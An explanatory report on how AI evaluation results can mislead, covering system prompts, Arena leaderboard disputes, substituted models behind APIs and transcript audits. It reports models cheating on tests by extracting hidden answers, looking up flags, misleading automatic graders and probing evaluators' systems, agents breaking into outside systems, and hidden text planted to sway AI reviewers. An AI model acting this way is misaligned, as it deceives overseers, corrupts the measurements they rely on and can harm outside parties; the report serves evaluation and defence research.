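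People often reveal facts about themselves in ordinary use before they ask anything political. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) imitated this in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users, identical except for a randomly assigned political identity, revealed that identity in small talk and then asked about a topic such as abortion or climate change. Grok adjusted its answers even on contentious subjects, such as gun control, where the user had expressed no view. A product with memory could carry the same clue into a conversation weeks later, and an evaluator testing a fresh account would not see the effect.

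Some changes to the system prompt make no visible difference. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when models should disregard stored memories, compared system prompts modelled on those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found no systematic effect on the failures it measures. The comparison used only 50 samples, too few to rule out a modest effect. The result is compatible with the political experiments, because all three prompts described a general-purpose assistant, whereas the personas in those experiments specified what the model should believe.

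### OpenAI's 100-fold difference

The 100-fold reduction in break-ins mentioned at the start comes from an evaluation that OpenAI built after its agents compromised outside systems during a test in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a model's tendency to break in "can drop over 100x" with the production ChatGPT harness and system prompt. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the experiments preliminary and says the baseline was the kind of lightweight, generic system prompt that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The production prompts for Codex encourage the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

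A ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A 100-fold drop from 50% leaves one bad run in 200, while a drop from 1% leaves one in 10,000. OpenAI gives neither the rates nor the number of runs, and "can drop" may describe the best result rather than the average. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the effect of each is unknown. The product OpenAI tested is also unclear, because the blog post and one passage of the technical report name ChatGPT, while another passage names Codex. The finding comes from a single set of hacking tasks, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* rightly warns against treating it as a general safety multiplier.

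Even so, a difference anywhere near this size means that a safety result from one configuration can't substitute for a result from another, in either direction. A low rate in the product would not show what the same weights do without the production prompt, and the July incident happened in a set-up without it. Developers who call a model through an API often write their own system prompts, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave the prompt out. The production version isn't always safer either, since the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler were live in a public product.

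Rare configurations can account for much of the total harm. Suppose 99% of a model's runs use the product and the rest use a bare prompt, and the model attacks outside systems in 0.01% of product runs and 1% of bare-prompt runs. In a million runs, it would make 99 attacks in the product and 100 with the bare prompt. An average over typical use would be accurate, but the developer would learn more from the two separate rates.

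An evaluator who wants to know how safe a product is should test it with its actual system prompt, tools and memory, and retest it when any of these change. To test a claim that a model won't do something dangerous, the evaluator should also remove the protective instructions and try prompts that push the model towards the behaviour.

### Hidden instructions to AI graders

When a model grades a piece of work, the work becomes part of the model's context, so its author can include instructions for the model. Some researchers have submitted papers for peer review with hidden text asking any AI reviewer for a favourable report. A human reviewer looking at the page would not notice this text, but an AI reviewer can read it. The same trick could work in a job application, a web page or code comments.

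The author can also be an AI agent. OpenAI found that some of its models tried to hide cheating by printing text designed to mislead the automatic graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. It also says that none of the observed attempts to alter the record of tool use affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

Even rewording that isn't meant to sway a grader can change its scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used a single Claude Sonnet model as the grader and gave it 12 versions of its instructions. Depending on the version, it judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. Across the six models it graded, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averaged 13.4 points, and rewording that kept the structure and framing the same could produce a gap of 10.8 points. Text written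 to sway a grader might well change the scores more.

Telling the grader to ignore any instructions inside the submitted work is a sensible precaution, and one of the eight kinds of prompt that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested. But it only adds one more instruction that competes with the others. It is safer to extract the text exactly as the grader will receive it, compare it with what a person sees on the page, and remove anything hidden before grading. If the work already has a score, the evaluator can grade it several times with the hidden text and several times without it to find out whether that text affected the score.

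## Is the model that was tested the one that people use?

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new open model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 points on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had not released the version that earned this score, and people could download only a different version of Maverick.

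### Two versions of Maverick

Meta disclosed this, though not prominently. Interconnects' *Llama 4* quotes Meta's launch post, which credits the score to "an experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that the small print described this version as "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

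In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena replied that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. According to the statement, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head battles and added the downloadable version to the site. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the downloadable version was in 32nd place on 12 April.

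In the published battles, the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the model fell only from second to fifth, so style was probably not its only advantage. The drop to 32nd place looks bigger than it was, because many models had nearly the same score.

Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality on services that had not yet set up the new model properly. That may explain some complaints about the released version, but not the Arena gap, since Meta acknowledged that the two versions were different. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's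 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known this first-hand.

The Verge says that Meta didn't explicitly break the site's rules. But a year earlier, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published a policy limiting the leaderboard to models that third parties could access. By that rule, the experimental version should not have been listed. Willison told The Verge, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

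### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that private versions were common on the site and that a few large companies gained most from them. The study combined several sources covering about two million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

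LMArena's public data leave out private models. To find them for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers collected 5,800 random battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, all tested shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on LMArena's separate image-understanding leaderboard. Models can be wrong about who made them, so these counts are approximate. The paper's NeurIPS 2025 abstract refers to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

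Singh and colleagues found that large companies had other advantages too:

- **Exposure:** on their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.
- **Data:** Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Companies that serve their own models see every prompt sent to them. Others could request only 20% of the data involving their models.
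- **Retirement:** 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and to nearly 90% of open ones.

Prompts from the site are useful for training because people often ask the same things again. In a sample of prompts sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained a small model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. GPT-4o chose between each version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

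| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on general knowledge fell slightly. The training data clearly suited this kind of prompt, but one multiple-choice test can't show whether the model also became more helpful elsewhere.

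Retirement can distort the ranking because of how the site calculates scores. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that:

P(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the method infers that A would usually beat C, even if A and C are never compared directly. This works only while the prompts stay similar. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a multilingual model that was removed early could not benefit from the increase. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

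### How much can luck add to the best of 27?

Private testing also lets a company try many versions and publish only the best result. Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will usually be too high.

Suppose *N* versions have the same true score *μ*, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error *σ*. The expected value of the highest score is then:

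E[max] = *μ* + *m*ₙ*σ*, where *m*ₙ = ∫ *z* · *N* · *φ*(*z*) · *Φ*(*z*)ᴺ⁻¹ d*z*

*φ* is the standard normal density, and *Φ* is the share of the distribution below *z*. The integral gives the average value of the largest of *N* random draws, which is 1.54 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27.

To convert this into Arena points, we need the standard error of a score. If a model faces equally strong opponents and there are no ties, its win rate over *n* votes has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. Near 50%, one percentage point of win rate equals about seven Arena points, so the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

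| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

An extra 13 points raises a model's expected win rate against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 52%, but it can move the model up several places when scores are close.

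Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097 with nine models in between.

Real versions usually differ in quality, so the highest score reflects true differences as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes. On average, the highest measured score will be about 42 points above the average version's true score, with about 38 of those points coming from the top-scoring version's true advantage and 4 from luck. Most of the benefit of private testing may therefore come from finding the version that Arena voters like best.

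If the company releases the version that earned the score, the score is a nearly accurate measure of what voters like. It could still mislead readers who take it as a measure of general quality, and a rival that submits only one version can't choose among several. If the company releases a different version, as Meta did, the score doesn't describe the released model.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of the findings. Its strongest objection was to the estimated size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues' simulation is hard to defend because their text reports incompatible gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, a gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require the versions' measured scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points.

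LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The table gives 14 without ties, and ties would reduce that, so 11 is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck alone. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that appears to be LMArena's, says that the simulation mixed luck with true differences between versions, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

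LMArena also said that the effect "quickly goes to zero" because the site keeps collecting votes. That is too optimistic if the site pools votes from before and after the release. Suppose the best of 27 versions starts with 3,000 votes and a score that is 13 points too high. After 2,000 fresh votes, about 8 of those points remain, since the old votes make up three fifths of the total. Reducing the excess to a tenth of its original size would take 27,000 fresh votes. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove it at once.

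LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. The 17-point gap is 1.1 times its standard error, so it is no evidence of a real difference. But Singh and colleagues knew that the two copies were the same, and their point was that a company can pick whichever copy scores higher by chance. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably partly real.

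The two sides also disagreed about several facts:

- **Open models' share:** LMArena said that the study put it at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. The study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and lists open-weight models such as Llama separately. The two groups add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.
- **Training on Arena data:** LMArena objected that the 112% relative gain came from ArenaHard and an AI judge, not from the site's voters. That is right, and nobody has shown how much of it would carry over. The study's abstract does say that the gain was on ArenaHard.
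- **Equal treatment:** LMArena said that any company could test as many versions as it had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the claim that only favoured companies had access. But Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic labs, and say that before this study Cohere had never tested one.
- **Secrecy:** LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Willison (2024) quotes the relevant passage, which allows companies to test such models anonymously. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test multiple versions, which suggests that the old one had not.

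LMArena added that it had always published results only for publicly available models. Its listing of the experimental Maverick is a clear exception.

### What the site requires now

LMArena changed its policy several times after the dispute. A 2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* states that all companies may test multiple versions of a model before release. It also promises a public list of retired models from June and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July.

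Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the Maverick problem more directly. A company can put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before its full release if it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena also marks a score from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. It originally planned to do this only when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

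A later, undated version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. It drops a sentence that let the company choose a system prompt for its model, which could differ from the prompt in the company's own product. It is unclear from the new version whether companies can still choose one.

Arena has not adopted the study's two main recommendations, which were to publish the score of every version tested and to limit how many a company can test at once (Singh and colleagues suggested three). In its newer policies, Arena promises only "portions" of the site's data and no longer promises every leaderboard vote. The written confirmation applies only to models listed before their full release, and Arena doesn't explain in the policy how it would discover a difference.

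### One open model, many companies

The released weights don't always identify what people use either, because many companies may serve the same open model. Epoch AI tested five open models, including gpt-oss 120B and Zhipu's GLM-4.6, by sending the same GPQA-Diamond questions to each through different companies. It averaged four runs for each and found that every model's scores differed between companies. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many of these companies, paid for the runs on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

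Much of the variation came from ordinary faults in the service:

- **Truncated answers:** some companies returned empty or incomplete replies, or stopped the model earlier than their advertised limit. If a model would get 80% of questions right and a company cuts off a random tenth of its answers, the score falls to 72%.
- **Limits that are too low:** gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions. Some companies didn't allow that many, so Epoch AI left them out of that test.
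- **Rate limits:** busy companies rejected some requests. Epoch AI counted requests that kept failing as wrong answers, so the affected scores partly measure whether the service was available.
- **Lost settings:** gpt-oss has three levels of reasoning effort. OpenRouter did not pass the chosen level to Amazon Bedrock correctly, and the model performed the same at all three. An evaluator might have concluded that more reasoning didn't help.

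Epoch AI found that companies served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. This gives some support to Al-Dahle's explanation for the early complaints about Llama 4. It is also a problem for evaluators, who usually want to test a model in its first week.

Even the choice of API can change a model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench between its own API and the widely used one that OpenAI introduced. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. Both companies had a reason to promote the API that did better, but an evaluator who uses an unsuitable API can still underestimate a model.

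The developer's own service is the natural reference, but an evaluator with a secret test may prefer another company that offers the model with better data protection. The evaluator can first try to reproduce a known score on a public benchmark through that company's service. Arena has faced a similar choice. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2026 it replaced the scores of two image models that it had tested through another company, fal.ai, with scores from the models' own service.

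Counting failed requests as wrong answers is reasonable when choosing which company to buy from, because a customer also loses those answers. For a claim about the model, the evaluator should repeat or exclude the failed requests and report how many there were. Excluding truncated answers can create a different bias, since a model often gives its longest answers to the hardest questions.

### Services that combine models

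Sometimes more than one model answers under a single name. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. If the service diverts a share *q* of a benchmark's questions, then:

service score = (1 − *q*)*A* + *qB*

Here *A* is the main model's score on the questions it answers, and *B* is the weaker model's score on the questions passed to it. Suppose *A* is 80% and *B* is 60%. A general test that triggers the safeguard on 2% of questions gives a score of 79.6%, almost the same as the main model's. A hacking test that triggers it on half the questions gives 70%. That score may be accurate for the service, but it would be poor evidence of how dangerous the main model is without its safeguards.

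In June 2026, the chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, called comparisons involving such services unfair. A good argument for this view is that if one entry can use several models and another is a single set of weights, the difference between them is partly due to engineering. The developer of the open model could also add a second model, and might gain from it.

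Evaluators can justifiably test services, because those are what customers buy, provided that the leaderboard describes the entry as a service. Falling back to a weaker model can lower the score if the main model would have answered well, or raise it if the main model would have refused, since a refusal usually earns nothing. A useful report would give the share of questions diverted to the weaker model, with separate scores for those questions and the rest.

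Arena's 2025 policy addressed part of this problem. It allowed a company to list a service built on other companies' models if the company disclosed every model inside, kept the service unchanged while it was listed, and accepted a "third-party" label. The latest version admits only "first-party foundation models" and has no rule for when a developer's own service diverts requests to another model. Arena's web development leaderboard already marks some entries "codex-harness", so a similar label for fallback models would be easy to add.

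Claude Fable 5's Arena scores also show that the votes counted under a model's name can change. Arena added the model to several leaderboards on 10 June. On 12 July it restricted the scores on four of them to votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason. The main text leaderboard was not among the four, so the model's score there may still have included June votes.

### Testing which model an API serves

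A customer who suspects a substitution can compare the service's replies with replies from the published weights. Comparing how often each reply occurs is better than comparing benchmark scores, because two models can get the same score with different answers.

Suppose that, given a single prompt asking for a random number from 1 to 10, the published weights return 7 half the time, while a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save money, does so 40% of the time. If the tester already knows the 50% figure precisely, about 190 replies from the copy are enough to detect the difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

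*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extended this idea to whole replies. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from the published weights, then measures how similar they are:

MMD² = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The function *k* measures the similarity of two replies, *x* and *x*′ come from the service, and *y* and *y*′ come from the published weights. If both sources produce the same distribution of replies, replies are on average as similar across sources as within them, and the result is zero. To judge whether an observed value is too large to be chance, the tester shuffles the source labels many times and checks how often the result is at least as large.

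With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against a range of changes, so it missed a typical change about 23% of the time. When the researchers applied it to companies serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. This doesn't show that the replies were worse or that anyone meant to deceive customers. A hidden system prompt, a faulty template or different software could also cause the difference.

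Substitution is much harder to detect if it affects only some requests. Suppose the company in the random-number example sends one request in ten to the quantised copy. The share of replies that are 7 falls from 50% to 49%, so the tester needs nearly 20,000 replies instead of 190. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests using only the text are weak against subtle or adaptive substitutions. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

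Epoch AI notes that detecting quantisation and faults in how a company runs a model requires a correctly configured local copy of the model, knowledge of the company's software, and access to settings such as the random seed, which not all services expose. A company that recognises the test prompts could serve the correct model only for those. Passing the test therefore doesn't prove that ordinary customers get the same model. Stronger assurance would need cryptographic or hardware proof of what ran.

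Outsiders can't check a closed model against published weights. They can send it the same prompts every week and compare the replies, which may reveal a change but not whether the original model was the one advertised.

Arena can check a company's written confirmation more easily than most outsiders can, because it already has the replies from private testing. After the release, it could send the same prompts to the public version, with the same system prompt and settings, and compare the replies. A difference as large as the one between the two Mavericks, whose replies differed in length and formatting, would probably show up within a few dozen replies.

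## What do transcripts show that scores do not?

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model had cheated. METR had to examine the transcripts to find those runs. With the grader's verdicts alone, it would have had only the highest estimate.

### Three time horizons for one model

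METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Skilled people first do most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

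Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model that METR had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that stated the expected answer.

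| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The estimates differ so much because a few runs on long tasks determine where the curve crosses 50%. According to METR (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite take people eight hours or more. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, its time horizon is about 10 hours. Raising the second figure to 75% gives a time horizon of 256 hours, even though nobody has tested the model on a task nearly that long. Reclassifying about a third of the runs on the longest tasks can therefore multiply the estimate by about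 25.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. That may well be right, but the time horizon test contributed little to the conclusion, and OpenAI, the company under evaluation, shared the other benchmark scores.

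Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That figure may be too low, since the model might have been able to finish the same tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs where it cheated can make the estimate too high, because if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well.

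METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer. With more long tasks, the time horizon estimate should depend less on a handful of runs, but evaluators still have to decide how to count a run in which the model cheats.

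### Passing without solving

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, gives some idea of how often a model that cheats could have solved the task without cheating. The study tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string, called the flag, by attacking a deliberately vulnerable program or deciphering a file. The puzzles come from past competitions, and former contestants have posted many of the solutions online.

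The agents had web search, and each model attempted every puzzle under three versions of the system prompt. The baseline version didn't mention cheating. The standard version told the agent to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the test's files. The severe version listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure.

The team audited all 1,518 transcripts, then left out the 23 runs of Grok 4.20 under the standard prompt because the model had mostly stopped without doing anything.

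| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Passes with signs of cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| All runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

The standard instruction raised the solve rate by ten points as honest passes replaced cheated ones, but the pass rates alone showed no clear effect.

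Claude Opus 4.8 changed the most. It passed 19 puzzles under the baseline prompt, only 8 of them cleanly, and 20 under the standard prompt, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of twelve clean passes. Counting the cheated baseline passes as failures would have given the model a solve rate of 35%, but it solved 87% of the puzzles without detected cheating under the standard prompt. This supports the suspicion that METR's 11.3 hours is too low, although the study did not include GPT-5.6 Sol.

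The instructions did not stop all cheating, and eight models still had cheated passes under the severe prompt. The number of runs in which the agent cheated by web search fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which it searched the test's own files or systems for the flag rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not done the latter under the baseline prompt did so under the severe one. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore recommend the instructions as a low-effort first measure, but still want evaluators to block the shortcuts in the environment.

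They also attribute the whole 15-point gap between the baseline pass and solve rates to cheating, which is too strong. Their audit counted a run as cheated if the agent searched for the puzzle or its competition by name, whether or not it found anything useful. Some of those agents may have found nothing and then solved the puzzle themselves. The audit could also have missed cheating, for example if a model remembered a published solution from its training data and entered it without searching.

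### Is it cheating if nobody forbade it?

The baseline prompt left the models free to use web search, so calling their searches cheating may be unfair, depending on the claim the evaluator wants to make.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is interested in whether a score is valid. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator implemented it. CAISI's *Background* adds that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating, whether or not the model understood it. By this definition, looking up the flag is cheating even if the prompt allows web search, because the score no longer measures hacking skill.

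The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating more narrowly, as taking a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules explicitly prohibit. This definition is more useful for deciding whether a model can be trusted to follow rules.

The Dreadnode study's baseline results show that web access can badly inflate agents' Cybench pass rates. These results are weak evidence of disobedience, since the agents had no rule to disobey. The 8.5% of runs under the severe prompt is better evidence, because those agents had a list of prohibited actions.

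### Why earlier audits found so much less

Hamin and Edelman reported in late 2025 that agents had cheated to solve Cybench tasks in 0.3% of CAISI's logs. Meerkat, a 2026 study by Stein, Brown and colleagues, audited transcripts from several benchmarks. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%, and implicated four models. Both figures are far lower than the Dreadnode figure of 37.1%.

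The three percentages differ partly because CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all runs, while the other two are shares of successful runs. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes were 15.4% of its 506 baseline runs, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate. Dreadnode's rate among successful runs is 11 times Meerkat's.

Kouremetis and colleagues give two more reasons. They counted searches by their apparent purpose, while Meerkat counted cases in which cheating had produced the solution. They also think that other evaluators' prompts may already have discouraged cheating. The second reason doesn't fit CAISI's audit. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that CAISI's Cybench prompts didn't tell models not to look up flags or solutions.

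The choice of models probably matters more in CAISI's case. CAISI searched old logs from models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that only o3 and GPT-5, two of the newest in the set, had successfully searched for answers. CAISI's agents also had to search the internet through command-line or Python tools, while Dreadnode's had a dedicated search tool.

Cheating rates also vary widely between tasks. CAISI found cheated solutions in about 0.3% of its SWE-bench Verified logs and 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs, where agents could crash a server by flooding it instead of exploiting the intended vulnerability. Kouremetis and colleagues cite earlier METR results of 0.7% on general tasks and more than 30% on research engineering. They also cite an audit of SWE-bench Pro in which 18% to 25% of Claude Opus models' passes came from fixes found in the project's history.

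The same model can attempt to cheat at very different rates under different rules. AISI's tasks explicitly limited what the agent could do. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI tested five models with 475 runs each. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%. In the Dreadnode study, the same model attempted to cheat in 56.5% of runs under the baseline prompt, 30.4% under the standard prompt and 8.7% under the severe prompt. A cheating rate therefore depends on the pipeline as much as a score does, so an evaluator can't assume that a rate from one benchmark holds on another.

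Attempts are also much more common than successes. Every model for which CAISI reported flag guesses had guessed at least one Cybench flag from clues in the prompt, and none ever guessed correctly. Failed attempts leave the score unchanged but can still matter for safety. In one AISI test, a configuration error had made the task impossible, so the model could only score zero whether it gave up or kept trying. It tried so persistently to reach AISI's own evaluation systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

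### When the harness supplies the answer

A submitter can also build the answers into the harness. This can produce the same pass as a model looking up the answer, but it is not evidence about the model's honesty. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks to which companies submit their own results, uses "reward hacking" for a model that exploits a loophole and reserves "cheating" for a submitter who changes the benchmark to help an agent or gives the agent information about particular tasks.

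It lists these cases:

- **OB-1, from OpenBlock:** one submission had altered time limits. The company said it hadn't known that this was against the rules, and resubmitted. OB-1 also stored encrypted solutions inside its program. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- **Pilot, from QuantFlow:** the submission uploaded each task's test files along with the agent. The company called this an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry and invited QuantFlow to resubmit.
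- **ForgeCode:** the agent starts each task by writing itself a file of notes. In several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in the file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores of those runs to zero.

ForgeCode's case falls between cheating and reward hacking. The harness had the agent prepare notes, but filling them with a downloaded solution may have been the model's choice. Terminal-Bench lists the case as cheating but applied its penalty for reward hacking.

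An auditor can often tell whether the model found the answer or was given it by checking where the answer first appears in the transcript. If it appears before the model's first action, the harness supplied it or the task leaked it. This can happen by accident, as with the TAU-bench harness that included real test cases among its examples. If the answer first appears in a search result, the model probably went looking for it, though the auditor should check whether the harness included an instruction to do so.

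Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run on its 2.0 leaderboard. An AI judge reads all of them, and any run with reward hacking scores zero. If the submitter cheated, Terminal-Bench removes the whole submission. Submitters can contest the judge's findings. Terminal-Bench also plans to publish the judge so that submitters can check their runs before submitting, but a dishonest submitter could use it to find out which shortcuts it misses.

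The larger weakness is that the submitter produces the transcripts. A harness with encrypted solutions could write the answer into the environment without showing it to the model, or leave that step out of the log. Terminal-Bench checks automatically for altered settings and relies on other people to spot the rest. It would have much better evidence if it ran the submitted harness itself.

### What transcripts explain about failures

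Transcripts can also show why a run failed, and two systems with the same low score may need different fixes. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on the same Terminal-Bench task, which required the agent to make a Python package for analysing knots work with a newer version of the NumPy library. Both runs scored zero.

In Google's ADK harness, the agent ran six commands to inspect the code and the machine, then stalled until time ran out. In the LangGraph harness, it took 22 steps. It patched the code, built and installed the package, and got the documentation's example to work, but ran out of time before running the project's tests. The LangGraph agent might have needed only a few more minutes, while more time would probably not have helped the ADK agent.

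The transcript shows where the ADK run stopped but not why. One pair of runs is also too little evidence to blame the harness, although LangGraph scored higher than ADK on the whole benchmark (74.1% against 63.0%).

Wang and colleagues also score each run automatically on several aspects of the process, but some of these scores are misleading on their own. The ADK agent had barely started the task, yet its run got full marks for valid tool calls because its six commands were well formed. The LangGraph run, which got further, scored zero because its last command was cut off.

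ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines two models that both scored under half a percent. For the 160 replays it studied, ARC Prize wrote down the correct strategy for each game and had coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning. People then checked the findings. Three problems came up repeatedly:

- The model noticed what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. This was the most common problem.
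- It mistook the game for one it knew, such as Tetris or Breakout.
- It finished a level without understanding how.

In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets to fill them. The first level counted toward its score, although the replay suggests that the model won it by luck.

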